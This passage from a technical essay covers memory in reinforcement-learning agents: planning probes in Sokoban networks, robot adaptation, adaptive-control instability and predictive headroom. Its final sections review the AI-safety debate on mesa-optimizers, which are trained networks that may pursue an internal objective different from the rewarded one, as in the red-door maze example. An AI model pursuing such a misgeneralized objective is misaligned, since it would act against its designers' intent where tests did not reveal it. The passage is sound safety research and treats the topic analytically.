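Even the behavioural match may not extend to harder tasks. These bandits had two arms and 20 pulls. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² fell well short of the Gittins method. Mikulik and colleagues note that a policy is Bayes-optimal only if the network can represent the optimum and training reaches it, which may not happen in more complex tasks. When they replaced the LSTM with networks that received only a fixed window of recent steps, short windows reduced performance sharply. In some tasks, a window as long as the episode recovered nearly all the lost performance, but in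 others performance levelled off before that.

### A Bayesian agent with the wrong prior

A Bayes-optimal agent is optimal only for the distribution it trained on. Suppose the ideal coin predictor is tested on a device that strictly alternates between heads and tails. After every second toss, its counts are equal, so it predicts heads with probability 1/2. After each toss in between, it slightly favours the side that has just come up, which is always wrong. More tosses don't help it detect the pattern, because its two counts don't record their order. The device differs from the training coins in how each toss depends on the last, rather than in its bias.

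*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a general limitation of Bayes-optimal agents, which act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. People, in contrast, often become more cautious when they recognize that they lack knowledge. The paper changes the training to make agents sensitive to this lack of knowledge and, separately, to risk. Its tests are basic decision-making experiments, so they don't show whether the approach would make a robot more careful on an unfamiliar surface.

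### A puzzle agent that benefits from extra time

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board and the rules never change, so it has no hidden parameters to infer. Memory can still help by letting the agent continue a calculation from one move to the next.

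Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a model of the game or a search procedure. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In the main version, three layers of memory each update three times before every move, and these updates are called ticks. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels from the standard set. An ordinary LSTM without the board layout solved 74%, and an agent designed to simulate future moves solved 84%.

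They then tested whether the agent could use extra time. They replaced up to the first ten moves of a level with actions that did nothing, so the board stayed the same while the network kept updating its memory. With this delay, the agent solved about 5% more of a set of medium-difficulty levels, but the ordinary LSTM didn't improve.

Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour. They expect an agent that plans to cope with new puzzles, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think, and their agent did all three. But these results don't show what the network does with the extra time.

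### Reading plans from the memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of agent and looked for plans in its memory. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

They trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the board, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, if either ever happened. Each probe took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer of memory stores for that square, and had 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle itself.

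The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the memory. Adding neighbouring squares to their input hardly improved them, so each square's part of the plan is stored at that square. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

The routes grew over successive ticks, often several at once, with some extending forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, a pattern known as bidirectional search. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans came steadily closer to what the agent later did.

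Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in a network of the same design. Their probe for box movements predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Giving the agent six extra steps before its first move raised the success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 lowered it slightly. On levels it solved only with the extra steps, the agent without them tended to push its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

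### Editing the plans

Since a probe can find information that a network doesn't use, both groups also changed the plans and watched what the agent did.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. Each probe supplies a direction in memory that stands for "never" or a particular move. The researchers added the "never" direction to the squares on the short route and the direction of the first move to the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random directions.

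| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edit changed only the short route and the start of the long one. In the examples shown, the network filled in the rest of the long route, so the edit did more than force a single move. The random edits also worked quite often, though their success varied widely, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the short route.

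Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult levels that they had not designed for the purpose. Their edits to box directions changed the agent's behaviour as intended 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end. Edits to the agent's own route worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% in the best case.

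The low figure for the agent's route is consistent with the first study. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route at every step and always offered a workable alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time, so the rest of the memory still contained the old plan. Still, the low figure suggests that the plan for the boxes matters more than the plan for the agent's route, and that the agent works out much of its own path from the box plan.

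In most cases, when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a bad plan, the network formed a better one and followed it. They had disturbed the contents of the policy's memory rather than the board. Flint's square-root program recovers in a similar way after someone overwrites its estimate.

### Whether the network compares alternatives

The two groups disagree about how the network arrives at its plan. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it first plans an attractive route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. In others, it changes which box should go to which target. They take this as a sign that the network evaluates and revises its plans, but their evidence is a set of examples rather than a measurement.

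Taufeeque and colleagues also saw the network change its plan. They define search more strictly, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and they couldn't decode a value for each plan. The benefit of extra thinking time didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

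Both views fit a network that extends routes square by square and drops those that lead nowhere. If a wall blocks a route, the network may be unable to connect that route to a target, and the route may fade while a longer one survives. This would improve the plan without giving any route an overall score. If a probe finds no score, that is weak evidence against one, because the network could store it in a form the probe can't detect.

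*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies channels in the network's memory that carry the planned paths and small filters that extend them. It also reports a form of backtracking, in which the network retreats from a path that fails. Many search algorithms backtrack, so this partly supports Bush and colleagues' account. Whether it makes the network an internal optimizer depends on the definition used.

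### Moving in order to think

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in cycles before its first important push. During these cycles, the decoded plan changed 60% faster than at other times. Each step carries a small penalty, so the cycles should be wasteful. To test whether the agent was using the time, they trained a version that could also stand still for a slightly smaller penalty. This version spent the same total number of steps in cycles, but it stood still for more of them.

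They conclude that training rewards the agent for delaying moves it can't take back. Circling leaves the board unchanged and reveals nothing new, because the agent can already see the whole board. It only gives the network more ticks before the next irreversible move. This may explain why a forced delay improves results, since the agent doesn't always take enough time by itself.

The calculation also works on boards larger than those in training. The network's final layer accepts only a 10 × 10 grid, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with their probes and used the decoded plan to select moves. The modified network solved some much larger puzzles, including one of 13 × 17 squares. The recurrent part has therefore learned a procedure that doesn't depend on board size, though the rules were the same as in training.

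### A learning rule inside a Transformer

A third possibility is that a network with fixed weights carries out a standard learning algorithm on the data in its memory. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies this for temporal-difference learning, a common way of estimating the future reward from each state. After moving from state s to s′ with reward r, it updates the estimated value V:

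V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the step size and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose V(s) is 0, V(s′) is 10, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target for V(s) is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Because α is 0.5, V(s) moves halfway to the target, from 0 to 5.

The experiments train the Transformer on many randomly generated processes. For each one, it receives a record of states and rewards and has to estimate values in that process. The trained weights came to implement the temporal-difference update. The paper also compares the Transformer's estimates, and their sensitivity to changes in the input, with those of the explicit update rule. The main conclusion held for several variants of the network.

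This set-up is much simpler than the tasks given to RL² or the Adaptive Agent. The processes have no actions, so the network makes no choices and has no reason to explore. The main analysis uses a simplified form of attention, and an additional experiment uses the standard form. The weights were also trained with temporal-difference learning, so the network runs the same kind of rule that was used to train it. These results show that a Transformer can learn to run a recognizable learning rule, but they don't show that agents that explore and act do so.

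### How far this reaches for robots and large agents

None of the studies of the robot hand, LocoFormer and the Adaptive Agent replaced one decoded belief with another to see how the behaviour changed.

Scale is one obstacle. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, and the Adaptive Agent has more than 250 times as many. The Sokoban network's memory is also laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look for each part of a plan. A robot's memory has no such layout, and its plans can't be described as one of four directions per square. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a non-recurrent Sokoban network, but say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

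The Bayesian comparison is difficult for a legged robot on unknown ground because nobody can calculate the exact Bayes-optimal policy. Mikulik and colleagues point out that an exact solution isn't essential, since their method can compare any two agents. The main problem in complex tasks would be collecting histories that cover enough of what the agent could experience.

RMA is probably the easiest of the robot systems to study this way, because researchers can directly overwrite its eight-number estimate of the dynamics. The tests on Cassie only froze that estimate. A test closer to the Sokoban edits would insert the estimate from an oily floor while the robot walks on dry ground, and check whether the robot switches to the gait it uses on oil.

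## Whether memory widens the basin in kind or only in degree

Decoding a network can show how it uses its memory, but not how much the memory helps it recover. For that we have to compare basins, and "memory widens the basin" can mean three different things:

- Wider margins: at parameter values that a fixed policy already handles, a policy with memory recovers from more starting states.
- Incompatible values: a policy with memory handles a set of values that no single fixed policy of the same class can handle.
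- New kinds of change: a policy with memory recovers from a kind of change that never occurred in training.

Wider margins would be a difference of degree. Handling incompatible values or new kinds of change would be a difference in kind.

For simple plants, we can determine mathematically whether a set of values is incompatible, but the answer depends on which fixed policies we allow. In the plant with the unknown sign, no proportional controller works for both signs, but the band law does, even though it has no memory.

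Even with the failure limit of 10, memory isn't necessary there if the policy observes x exactly. The policy can do nothing until |x| passes 4.42, then push by 0.05 in whichever direction gives the next state an even first decimal if b = +1 and an odd one if b = −1. Once |x| passes 6.63, it infers the sign of b from that digit and cancels x. This law recovers from |x| up to 6.63, close to the 6.67 that no policy can exceed, though a disturbance of 0.1 would make it fail. By contrast, no memoryless law works across Shakouri and colleagues' set of plants, so memory makes a difference in kind there.

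### What each experiment supports

| System | Fixed comparator | Result with memory | Test compared with training | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² on bandits (10 pulls, 5 arms) | Any memoryless policy | Reward of 6.7 instead of 5.0 | New bandits from the same distribution | Incompatible values |
| Puck-pushing arm | Memoryless policy | 89% success instead of 67% | Real arm after simulation | At least wider margins, weakly |
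| Block-turning hand | Two memoryless policies | Median of 13 targets instead of 3.5 and 3 | Real hand after simulation | At least wider margins, if the hand's condition was similar |
| Rubik's Cube hand | None | No comparison | Real hand; locked joints in simulation | None of the three |
| RMA, simulated | Fixed robust policy | 73.5% success instead of 62.4% | Slightly wider parameter ranges | At least wider margins |
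| A-RMA on Cassie, simulated | Fixed robust policy | Upright at friction of 0.2 instead of 0.3 | Just below the training minimum | A value that one fixed policy missed |
| SPARC, unfamiliar cars (Nürburgring) | Memoryless policy | 89.0% of cars finish instead of 81.9% | Unusual cars, mostly with familiar features | At least wider margins |
| SPARC after the game's update | Memoryless policy | 97.1% of cars finish instead of 74.8% | Unplanned change in the physics | Possibly new kinds of change |
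| Adaptive Agent | Its own first trial | Better on over 80% of tasks | New combinations of familiar rules | Incompatible values |
| LocoFormer, ten robots | None without memory | 0.96, against 0.78 for a short-memory policy told the kinematics | Unseen designs of familiar types | None clearly |
| LocoFormer, altered bodies | None without memory | Recoveries on video, without success rates | Locked knee, removed lower legs | New kinds of change, as demonstrations |

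The bandits are the clearest case of incompatible values. The observation is the same at every pull, so a memoryless policy can only choose each arm with a fixed probability. Each arm's average reward over all the bandits is 0.5, so every such policy averages a total reward of 5.0 over ten pulls.

The Adaptive Agent's improvement has a similar explanation. When a hidden rule determines which pair of objects to combine, no single pair works for every version of the rule, and a policy that retains nothing across resets can't improve from trial to trial.

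Showing that robots face incompatible values is harder. A success rate averages over many settings of the hidden parameters, so RMA's extra successes may come from settings where the fixed policy sometimes fell or from those where it always fell. Reporting the rate for each setting would distinguish the two. Even then, the experiment tests only one trained fixed policy, while the claim is about all fixed policies. Another one could do much better, since in Mráz and Biedenkapp's racing results a different training schedule greatly improved a memoryless driver.

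The evidence that memory helps with new kinds of change is mostly demonstrations. RMA crossed foam and mud after training on rigid ground, but the fixed robust policy was never tested on the real robot, so the two can't be compared there. After the racing game was updated, SPARC did far better than the basic memoryless policy, but so did a memoryless policy that was given the car's features.

A policy may handle a new kind of change because the change resembles a familiar one. Over half a second, for example, water sloshing in a tank may affect a robot much as a shifted centre of mass would. If the action that suits the shifted mass also suits the sloshing, the robot recovers even though its estimate is wrong. In the sign example, a changed growth factor also looks like a change in b, but the action that suits the estimate is far too weak. I therefore expect recovery from new kinds of change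 to depend on such resemblances, and no general result guarantees them.

### Testing whether memory is the cause

Comparing separately trained policies can mix the effect of memory with differences in network design or training. Switching off memory in a trained policy avoids that problem but, as with RMA, exaggerates the benefit of memory.

OpenAI's block-turning experiment is a better test. In simulation, the recurrent policy beat the memoryless one only when training varied the dynamics. If memory had helped only by letting the policy estimate speeds from successive positions, it should also have helped when the dynamics were fixed. But randomized training often adds sensor noise, and a policy with memory can average that out without learning about friction or mass.

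LocoFormer's practice test is even better controlled, since only the practice time varied. It is good evidence that LocoFormer uses experience from several seconds earlier, though it doesn't rule out that a memoryless policy could do as well.

A memoryless policy can also adapt if the current state contains evidence about the hidden parameters. For instance, a car's speed halfway down a straight partly reveals the power of its engine. Memory may therefore add little even on a benchmark that varies the dynamics widely.

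### Predictive headroom

Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much is left for memory to add. Their "predictive headroom" is the improvement in predicting the next state that comes from learning θ, once the predictor knows the current state s and action a:

headroom = average of D( T_θ(s′ | s, a) ‖ T̄(s′ | s, a) )

Here T_θ gives the probabilities of the next state s′ when θ is known. T̄ is the best prediction without θ. It is a mixture of the T_θ, weighted by how often each θ occurs when that action is taken in that state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the extra loss from predicting with T̄ when T_θ is correct. The average runs over the recorded steps.

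For example, suppose a wind blows east or west with equal probability and always moves an agent one cell. If visits to a cell are equally common under both winds, learning the wind improves the prediction by ln 2 = 0.69. If nine in ten visits happen under the east wind, a predictor that doesn't know the wind can already give a move east probability 0.9. Learning the wind then improves the prediction by only −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33, although the wind is as strong as before.

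Smirnov and colleagues used a small grid surrounded by walls, with a hidden wind of random direction and strength. They also tested a grid in which actions fail with a hidden probability, and a moving point that one of four hidden corners attracts. For each environment, they calculated the effect of θ on prediction in three ways:

| Environment | Fixed reference states | Visited states, original weights for θ | Visited states, weights from visits |
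|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Failing actions | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attracting corner | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The last column is the headroom. In the wind grid, the drop from 0.871 to 0.620 occurs because the agent often ends up against a wall, where the wind has less effect. The drop to 0.077 occurs mainly because the agent's position already reveals much about the wind that carried it there. The failing actions also leave little headroom, because the hidden probability changes the next state only slightly to begin with.

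Resets remove evidence from the state. Moving the agent to a random position every ten steps raised the headroom in the wind grid from 0.078 to 0.411, and moving it every two steps raised the headroom to 0.723. With the attracting corner, resetting only the position every ten steps and keeping the velocity raised the headroom from 0.112 to just 0.143, while resetting both raised it to 0.473. The velocity seems to retain much of the evidence about which corner is pulling.

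All of these data came from random actions, and Smirnov and colleagues trained no policies. A trained policy visits other states, so its headroom has to be measured on its own data. Low headroom also doesn't mean that θ is useless for control. In the sign example, a policy that always chooses u = 0 has no headroom, because the next state is 1.5x for either sign, but knowing the sign would still let it choose actions that stop the state from growing.

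### Identification has to finish before failure

The state may get worse while a policy is learning the dynamics. Suppose x grows by half at every step and the system fails when |x| reaches 10. A policy that needs n steps to identify the plant, and can't control it until then, recovers only if |x| starts below about 10/1.5ⁿ. This limit is 6.7 for one step, 3.0 for three and 1.3 for five.

Falling robots face the same limit. If a mass is balanced one metre above a single foot, a small uncorrected lean grows about 2.5-fold in half a second and 260-fold in two seconds. A robot that needs two seconds to identify its body therefore has to balance tolerably well before it has done so. LocoFormer's four-legged robot could take 2 to 3 seconds to adapt to a locked knee because it still had three working legs. On two point feet without ankle motors, it fell in the first trial.

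Memory can also preserve a wrong estimate, which is one possible reason why OpenAI's simulated hand coped less well with a joint locked mid-run than with one locked from the start. Some delay in correcting the estimate is unavoidable when readings are noisy. Averaging 100 readings instead of 25 halves the random error, but the old readings then take four times as long to drop out of the average after a sudden change.

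### Probing, and Nussbaum's controller

A policy can sometimes identify the dynamics faster by choosing informative actions, as in Feldbaum's dual control. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), optimal dual control is difficult to compute, so control theorists asked when probing gains nothing. Probing gains nothing if the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on past actions.

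A policy can learn about an unknown steady force without probing. If x′ = 1.5x + u + c plus noise, where c is the force, the policy can subtract 1.5x + u from x′ and learns the same amount about c whatever u it chooses. If instead x′ = 1.5x + b·u plus noise, with b unknown, a larger push gives more information about b. Suppose b is normally distributed with variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. A push of 0.1 reduces the variance of b only to 0.96, while a push of 1 reduces it to 0.20. RMA never learns to probe, which does no harm when the unknown is a steady force but could matter when it is the strength or direction of a motor.

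Nussbaum's controller probes by design. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts that Morse had conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilize every such linear plant without knowing the control direction, the sign of b. In 1983, Nussbaum disproved the conjecture with the controller u = N(k)·x, in which k grows at the rate x². If x changes at the rate ax + bu, the quantity x²/2 changes at the rate (a + bN(k))·x², which is a + bN(k) times the growth rate of k. Starting from x₀ and k = 0, this gives

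x²/2 = x₀²/2 + ak + b × (the integral of N from 0 to k).

If k grew without bound, the Nussbaum condition would make the average of N swing to arbitrarily large positive and negative values. The right-hand side would then become negative at some point for either sign of b, which is impossible because the left-hand side is a square. So k stays bounded and x goes to zero.

N(k) = k·sin√k meets the requirement, but N(k) = k·sin k does not, because its average stays between about −1 and 1 and so can't outweigh a large a.

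The guarantee holds from every starting state, but only if x may grow without limit. With N(k) = k·sin√k, a = 1 and b = +1, the gain first pushes the wrong way, and the formula gives a peak of √(x₀² + 69). Even if x starts very close to zero, it reaches about 8.3 before it turns back. If the plant fails at 8, this controller cannot recover from any nonzero starting state when b = +1.

### When adaptation destabilizes the loop

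The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists a known sign of b among the field's standard assumptions, along with a known delay and an upper limit on the plant's complexity. Nussbaum removed the need to know the sign. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) examined what happens when the real plant is more complex than the designer assumed.

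In their example, the designer assumes that the output y changes at the rate −y + 2u. The controller applies

u = k_y × (measured output) + k_r × (reference signal)

and adjusts both gains so that the output follows a model of the desired response. If the assumption were true, the ideal gains would be k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5, and an even stronger feedback gain would do no harm. The real plant also has a fast lag between command and effect, with a time constant of about 0.07 seconds. With this lag, the loop is stable only while k_y stays above about −17.

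A constant measurement error can push the gain past that limit. Rohrs and colleagues set the reference to zero and added an error of 3 to the measured output m. Because the desired output is zero, the controller treats all of m as error and changes k_y at the rate −m². In a steady state, m equals 3/(1 − 2k_y), which shrinks as the feedback gets stronger but never reaches zero. So k_y keeps falling from its starting value of −0.65 and, by this calculation, reaches −17 after about 800 seconds. Over that time m falls from 1.3 to below 0.1, so the loop seems to be improving until it becomes unstable. A fixed controller with k_y = −1 would have a constant error but stay stable.

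The simulations showed the same gradual drift followed by instability. Smaller errors only delayed the instability, and the time to failure grew as the inverse square of the error.

The reference signal can also cause instability. At 16.1 radians per second, the controlled plant lags by half a cycle, so corrections push the wrong way. A reference signal containing that frequency made the system unstable, while one with a frequency of 8 radians per second did not.

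In the report version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives unless someone fixed these problems. The 1985 paper allows use of the algorithms where a backup controller or another safety net can guarantee stability.

### Replies to the example

In a commentary published alongside the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström traced the drift to reference signals that contain too little information. With a constant reference, every pair of gains on the line k_r = 0.5 − k_y gives the right steady output in the designer's model, including the ideal pair (−1, 1.5) but also (−10, 10.5). Small disturbances can therefore move the gains along the line. A sufficiently strong, slow sine wave as the reference determines both gains and prevents this drift. If the reference can't be chosen, Åström suggests monitoring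 how informative it is, and adding probing signals or switching off adaptation when the reference isn't informative enough.

Rohrs and colleagues agree that informative signals can help but don't think they are always enough. The signals that destabilized the system in their example were already sufficiently informative by the usual measure. A signal also needs enough strength at low frequencies, and even then the system may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error. In the same year, two of them wrote a report with Åström, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985).

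Another remedy is to limit the gain. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that this keeps all signals bounded for a class of plants that includes Rohrs's example. In simulation, they limited the size of k_y to 16.7 and left k_r at its ideal value. The system stayed bounded under the sine wave that had caused instability, but became unstable again without the limit. Choosing a safe limit requires some knowledge of the lag. Bounded signals also don't guarantee good control, since their system settled into a repeating cycle when given a constant reference of 10.

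Later theorems show that some adaptive controllers tolerate an unmodelled part of the plant if it is small enough. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves such a result and discusses what it means for neural-network models. A larger network can leave less of the plant unmodelled, but it may also reduce how much error the loop tolerates.

Trained policies differ from Rohrs's controllers in ways that may protect them. RMA calculates each estimate afresh from half a second of history, so it can't accumulate small errors for minutes as k_y does. But a finite memory doesn't guarantee stability, because a wrong estimate can still produce actions whose results seem to confirm it. Long runs with a small, constant sensor error would be a useful test, since the controller in Rohrs's example appears to work for minutes before it fails.

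### Which dimensions to count

Measuring the basin is a problem because, under Flint's definition, we can enlarge any basin by adding dummy dimensions to the description of the system. Suppose a program repeatedly sets a variable to zero. Describing the variable with more bits enlarges the set of starting points while the target stays the same size, but the program is no better at recovering.

Memory adds dimensions in the same way. A recurrent network with 512 memory units has a far larger space of starting configurations than a memoryless one, so comparing their basin sizes would be meaningless. We can avoid this by starting the memory empty and comparing both policies on the same pairs of starting state and hidden parameters, as in the sign example. Tests that start with a wrong memory are also useful, but they measure a different kind of robustness, which a memoryless policy doesn't need.

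The hidden parameters can include some that have no effect. Automatic domain randomization keeps widening a parameter's range as long as the policy succeeds at its limits, so the range of a parameter with no effect would widen indefinitely. With ten parameters whose ranges all have width 1, the entropy per dimension is 0. Adding ten irrelevant parameters with ranges of width 7.4 raises it to 1, although the policy faces no new difficulty.

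Smirnov and colleagues' comparison at fixed reference states partly solves this problem, because a dummy parameter scores zero there. But it doesn't provide weights for the parameters that do matter, and any single figure for the size of a basin depends on those weights.

### Who resets the robot

LocoFormer learned to walk on two legs after falling, but a fallen robot doesn't return to its starting position by itself, and Liu and colleagues don't say who or what set it upright. By Flint's definition, the system that recovers from a fall consists of the policy, the robot and whatever resets it, so the basin belongs to that larger system. Without the reset, the first fall lies outside the basin, however much the policy learned from it.

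An ordinary reset also leaves the hidden parameters unchanged, but a real fall may change them. Biedenkapp separates conditions that the environment imposes from those that the agent's own behaviour changes, such as wear on its motors. A fall can bend a leg, so what the agent learned on the first attempt may no longer apply to the second.

Resets increase the value of memory too. In the wind grid, they removed the evidence accumulated in the state, which is why predictive headroom rose. After someone sets a fallen robot upright, its posture no longer shows how it fell, and only its memory retains that information. An agent trained with many resets therefore gains more from learning to use memory than a robot that must never fall.

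Researchers could make results comparable by reporting success without any reset and success after a stated number of resets, and by describing what each reset restored. A policy that also learned to stand up by itself would do part of the resetter's work, and its basin would include some falls.

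## Whether adaptive policies are internal optimizers

A basin shows which disturbances a policy recovers from, but not how the policy chooses its actions. The policy may compare possible actions at every step and pick the best, or it may apply a rule it already learned in training.

AI safety researchers care whether a network searches because a network that does has to score its options by some objective, which may not be the one its designers rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and it behaves the same way in those mazes in either case. If it learned to look for red things, it might navigate skilfully to a red object that isn't a door when placed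 in a maze with blue doors.

### Search, control and learned mappings

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through options, such as actions or plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer, which means the same as "internal optimizer".

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) defines an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its inventor did the search for a suitable design. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained that he wants to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, and that this is hard without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. According to the paper, no general and precise definition exists, and it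 remains an open question whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal.

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* argues that the definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process can try any option, see how well it scores and try another, and only the final choice matters. A controller gets only one run, and every action in it counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly one path, return to the launcher and fly a better one. A bandit player is also a controller, because every pull affects its total reward.

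The two kinds can be combined. A chess program has only one game to play, but it chooses each move by evaluating many possible ones. A guided missile may model its target's motion but still calculate its course from a formula. Demski points out that such a missile would not be an optimizer under the 2019 definition, although it has an objective and reasons about how to reach it. The test-push policy in the sign example works the same way. It has a model of the plant, an estimate of b and a target, but it never compares actions.

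Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* applies the distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search, while a mesa-controller is any learned strategy that steers effectively towards an objective, with or without search. Demski places several methods between brute-force search and a lookup table, including Newton's method, which improves one answer step by step, and calculus, which finds the answer directly. He sees no need to draw a line among them because he considers equally effective systems equally worrying, however they work internally.

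Richard Ngo objected that "mesa-controller" then includes any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are completely short-sighted, such as one that answers each question without steering anything beyond it, though he did not define short-sightedness exactly. He also suggested a second criterion: whether a network represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to choose actions.

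Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes systems by when the optimization happens:

- Direct optimization solves each new problem afresh. Given a problem h, it looks for the answer z that minimizes a loss L(z, h).
- Amortized optimization learns from many problems and their solutions. Training finds weights w for which a function f_w(h) comes close to the known solutions on average, and the system then answers every new problem with f_w(h).

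"Amortized" means that the computation used for training is spread over many later uses, each of which needs little computation. A direct optimizer can keep improving its answer with more computing time, whereas an amortized one is limited by its training data and by how well the learned function generalizes. Many systems combine the two, such as AlphaGo, which uses learned functions to guide a search through possible moves.

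### RMA's estimator and the sign plant

Kumar and colleagues describe RMA in almost the same terms. They note that engineers usually treat system identification as an optimization problem, and that a neural network can learn to map such problems to their solutions given enough solved examples. They speculate that RMA's estimator "effectively" learns to do this, one of several possible explanations they offer for why the method works.

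The description fits because the estimator returns its eight numbers in a single pass, without trying alternatives. Its training examples needed no search either, since the simulator supplied the hidden parameters. The base policy is also a single-pass network, so no part of RMA appears to search while the robot walks.

The sign plant shows why a wide basin can't distinguish search from a learned mapping. Suppose x = 4, the test push is 0.1, and the next state is 5.9. A policy that searches can predict the next state for each sign of b and compare:

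| Candidate | Predicted next state | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| b = +1 | 6.1 | 0.04 |
| b = −1 | 5.9 | 0 |

It picks b = −1. A policy that has learned the right mapping gets −1 directly from (4, 0.1, 5.9). Both then apply the same correction, so their basins are identical.

A failure outside the training range doesn't distinguish the search from the mapping either. If b is 4, the push takes the state to 6.4. The search still tests only +1 and −1, and it picks +1 because that value's prediction, 6.1, is closer to the observed state. A mapping that learned only the sign also gives +1. Both policies then send the state to −28.8. To identify b = 4, the search would need a wider range of candidates, and the mapping would need to have learned the division instead of just the sign.

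Search doesn't guarantee a wide basin, either. One reply to *Selection vs Control* points out that a search takes place within a model of the world, and if the model is wrong, the search may optimize nothing in the real environment. This makes it hard to treat internal search as a special case of Flint's optimizing systems, which he defines by where the whole system ends up.

### The debate over meta-RL

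Meta-RL agents became a test case for these definitions in 2020, after an interview with neuroscientist Matt Botvinick, a co-author of Wang and colleagues' paper. He described how recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning on related tasks had developed a second learning algorithm that nobody designed. Some AI safety researchers saw this as a clear case of learned optimization and a sign that such optimization would be hard to avoid. They pointed out that the agents kept improving after their weights were frozen, and that the learned procedure could differ from the algorithm that trained it.

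Critics replied that a much simpler rule could produce similar behaviour, such as usually repeating whatever had recently earned the most reward and occasionally choosing at random. They also argued that the result was predictable, and so was almost no evidence about whether the network searches. If part of the task is hidden, the best policy depends on history, so training that finds a good policy will produce one that changes its behaviour as evidence comes in.

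The earlier bandit with three pulls supports the critics. Finding the best policy takes Bayes' rule and a calculation over all later pulls, but the policy itself is just to pull U until it gives no reward, then switch to K. A policy that follows this rule earns the same average reward, 1.725, as one that repeats the calculation before every pull. Training can do the calculation in advance and leave only its result in the weights.

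The rule the critics suggested is too simple to explain some of Wang and colleagues' other results. In the bandit with an informative arm, the trained agent pulled that arm once and then switched to a target it had never tried, so it can't have been repeating a previously rewarded action. In the two-step task, it switched away from an action that had just led to a reward. But neither result requires search. For example, if a reward of 0.3 from the informative arm means that arm 3 is the target, a fixed mapping from rewards to arm numbers is enough.

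The decoded coin predictor supports the claim that these networks keep the same statistics as a Bayesian agent, which defenders of the learned-optimization reading could cite in reply. But keeping two counts isn't searching, since a network could apply a fixed rule to the counts instead of using them to evaluate possible actions.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as trying an option. Hubinger and colleagues cite the RL² paper as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. A bandit agent tries several arms and settles on a good one, but it tries them in the environment, where every bad pull reduces the reward it earns. In Demski's terms, this is control. The 2019 definition requires an internal search, and improvement from pull to pull doesn't show that the agent performs one.

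### Conjecture's argument that learned optimization is the default

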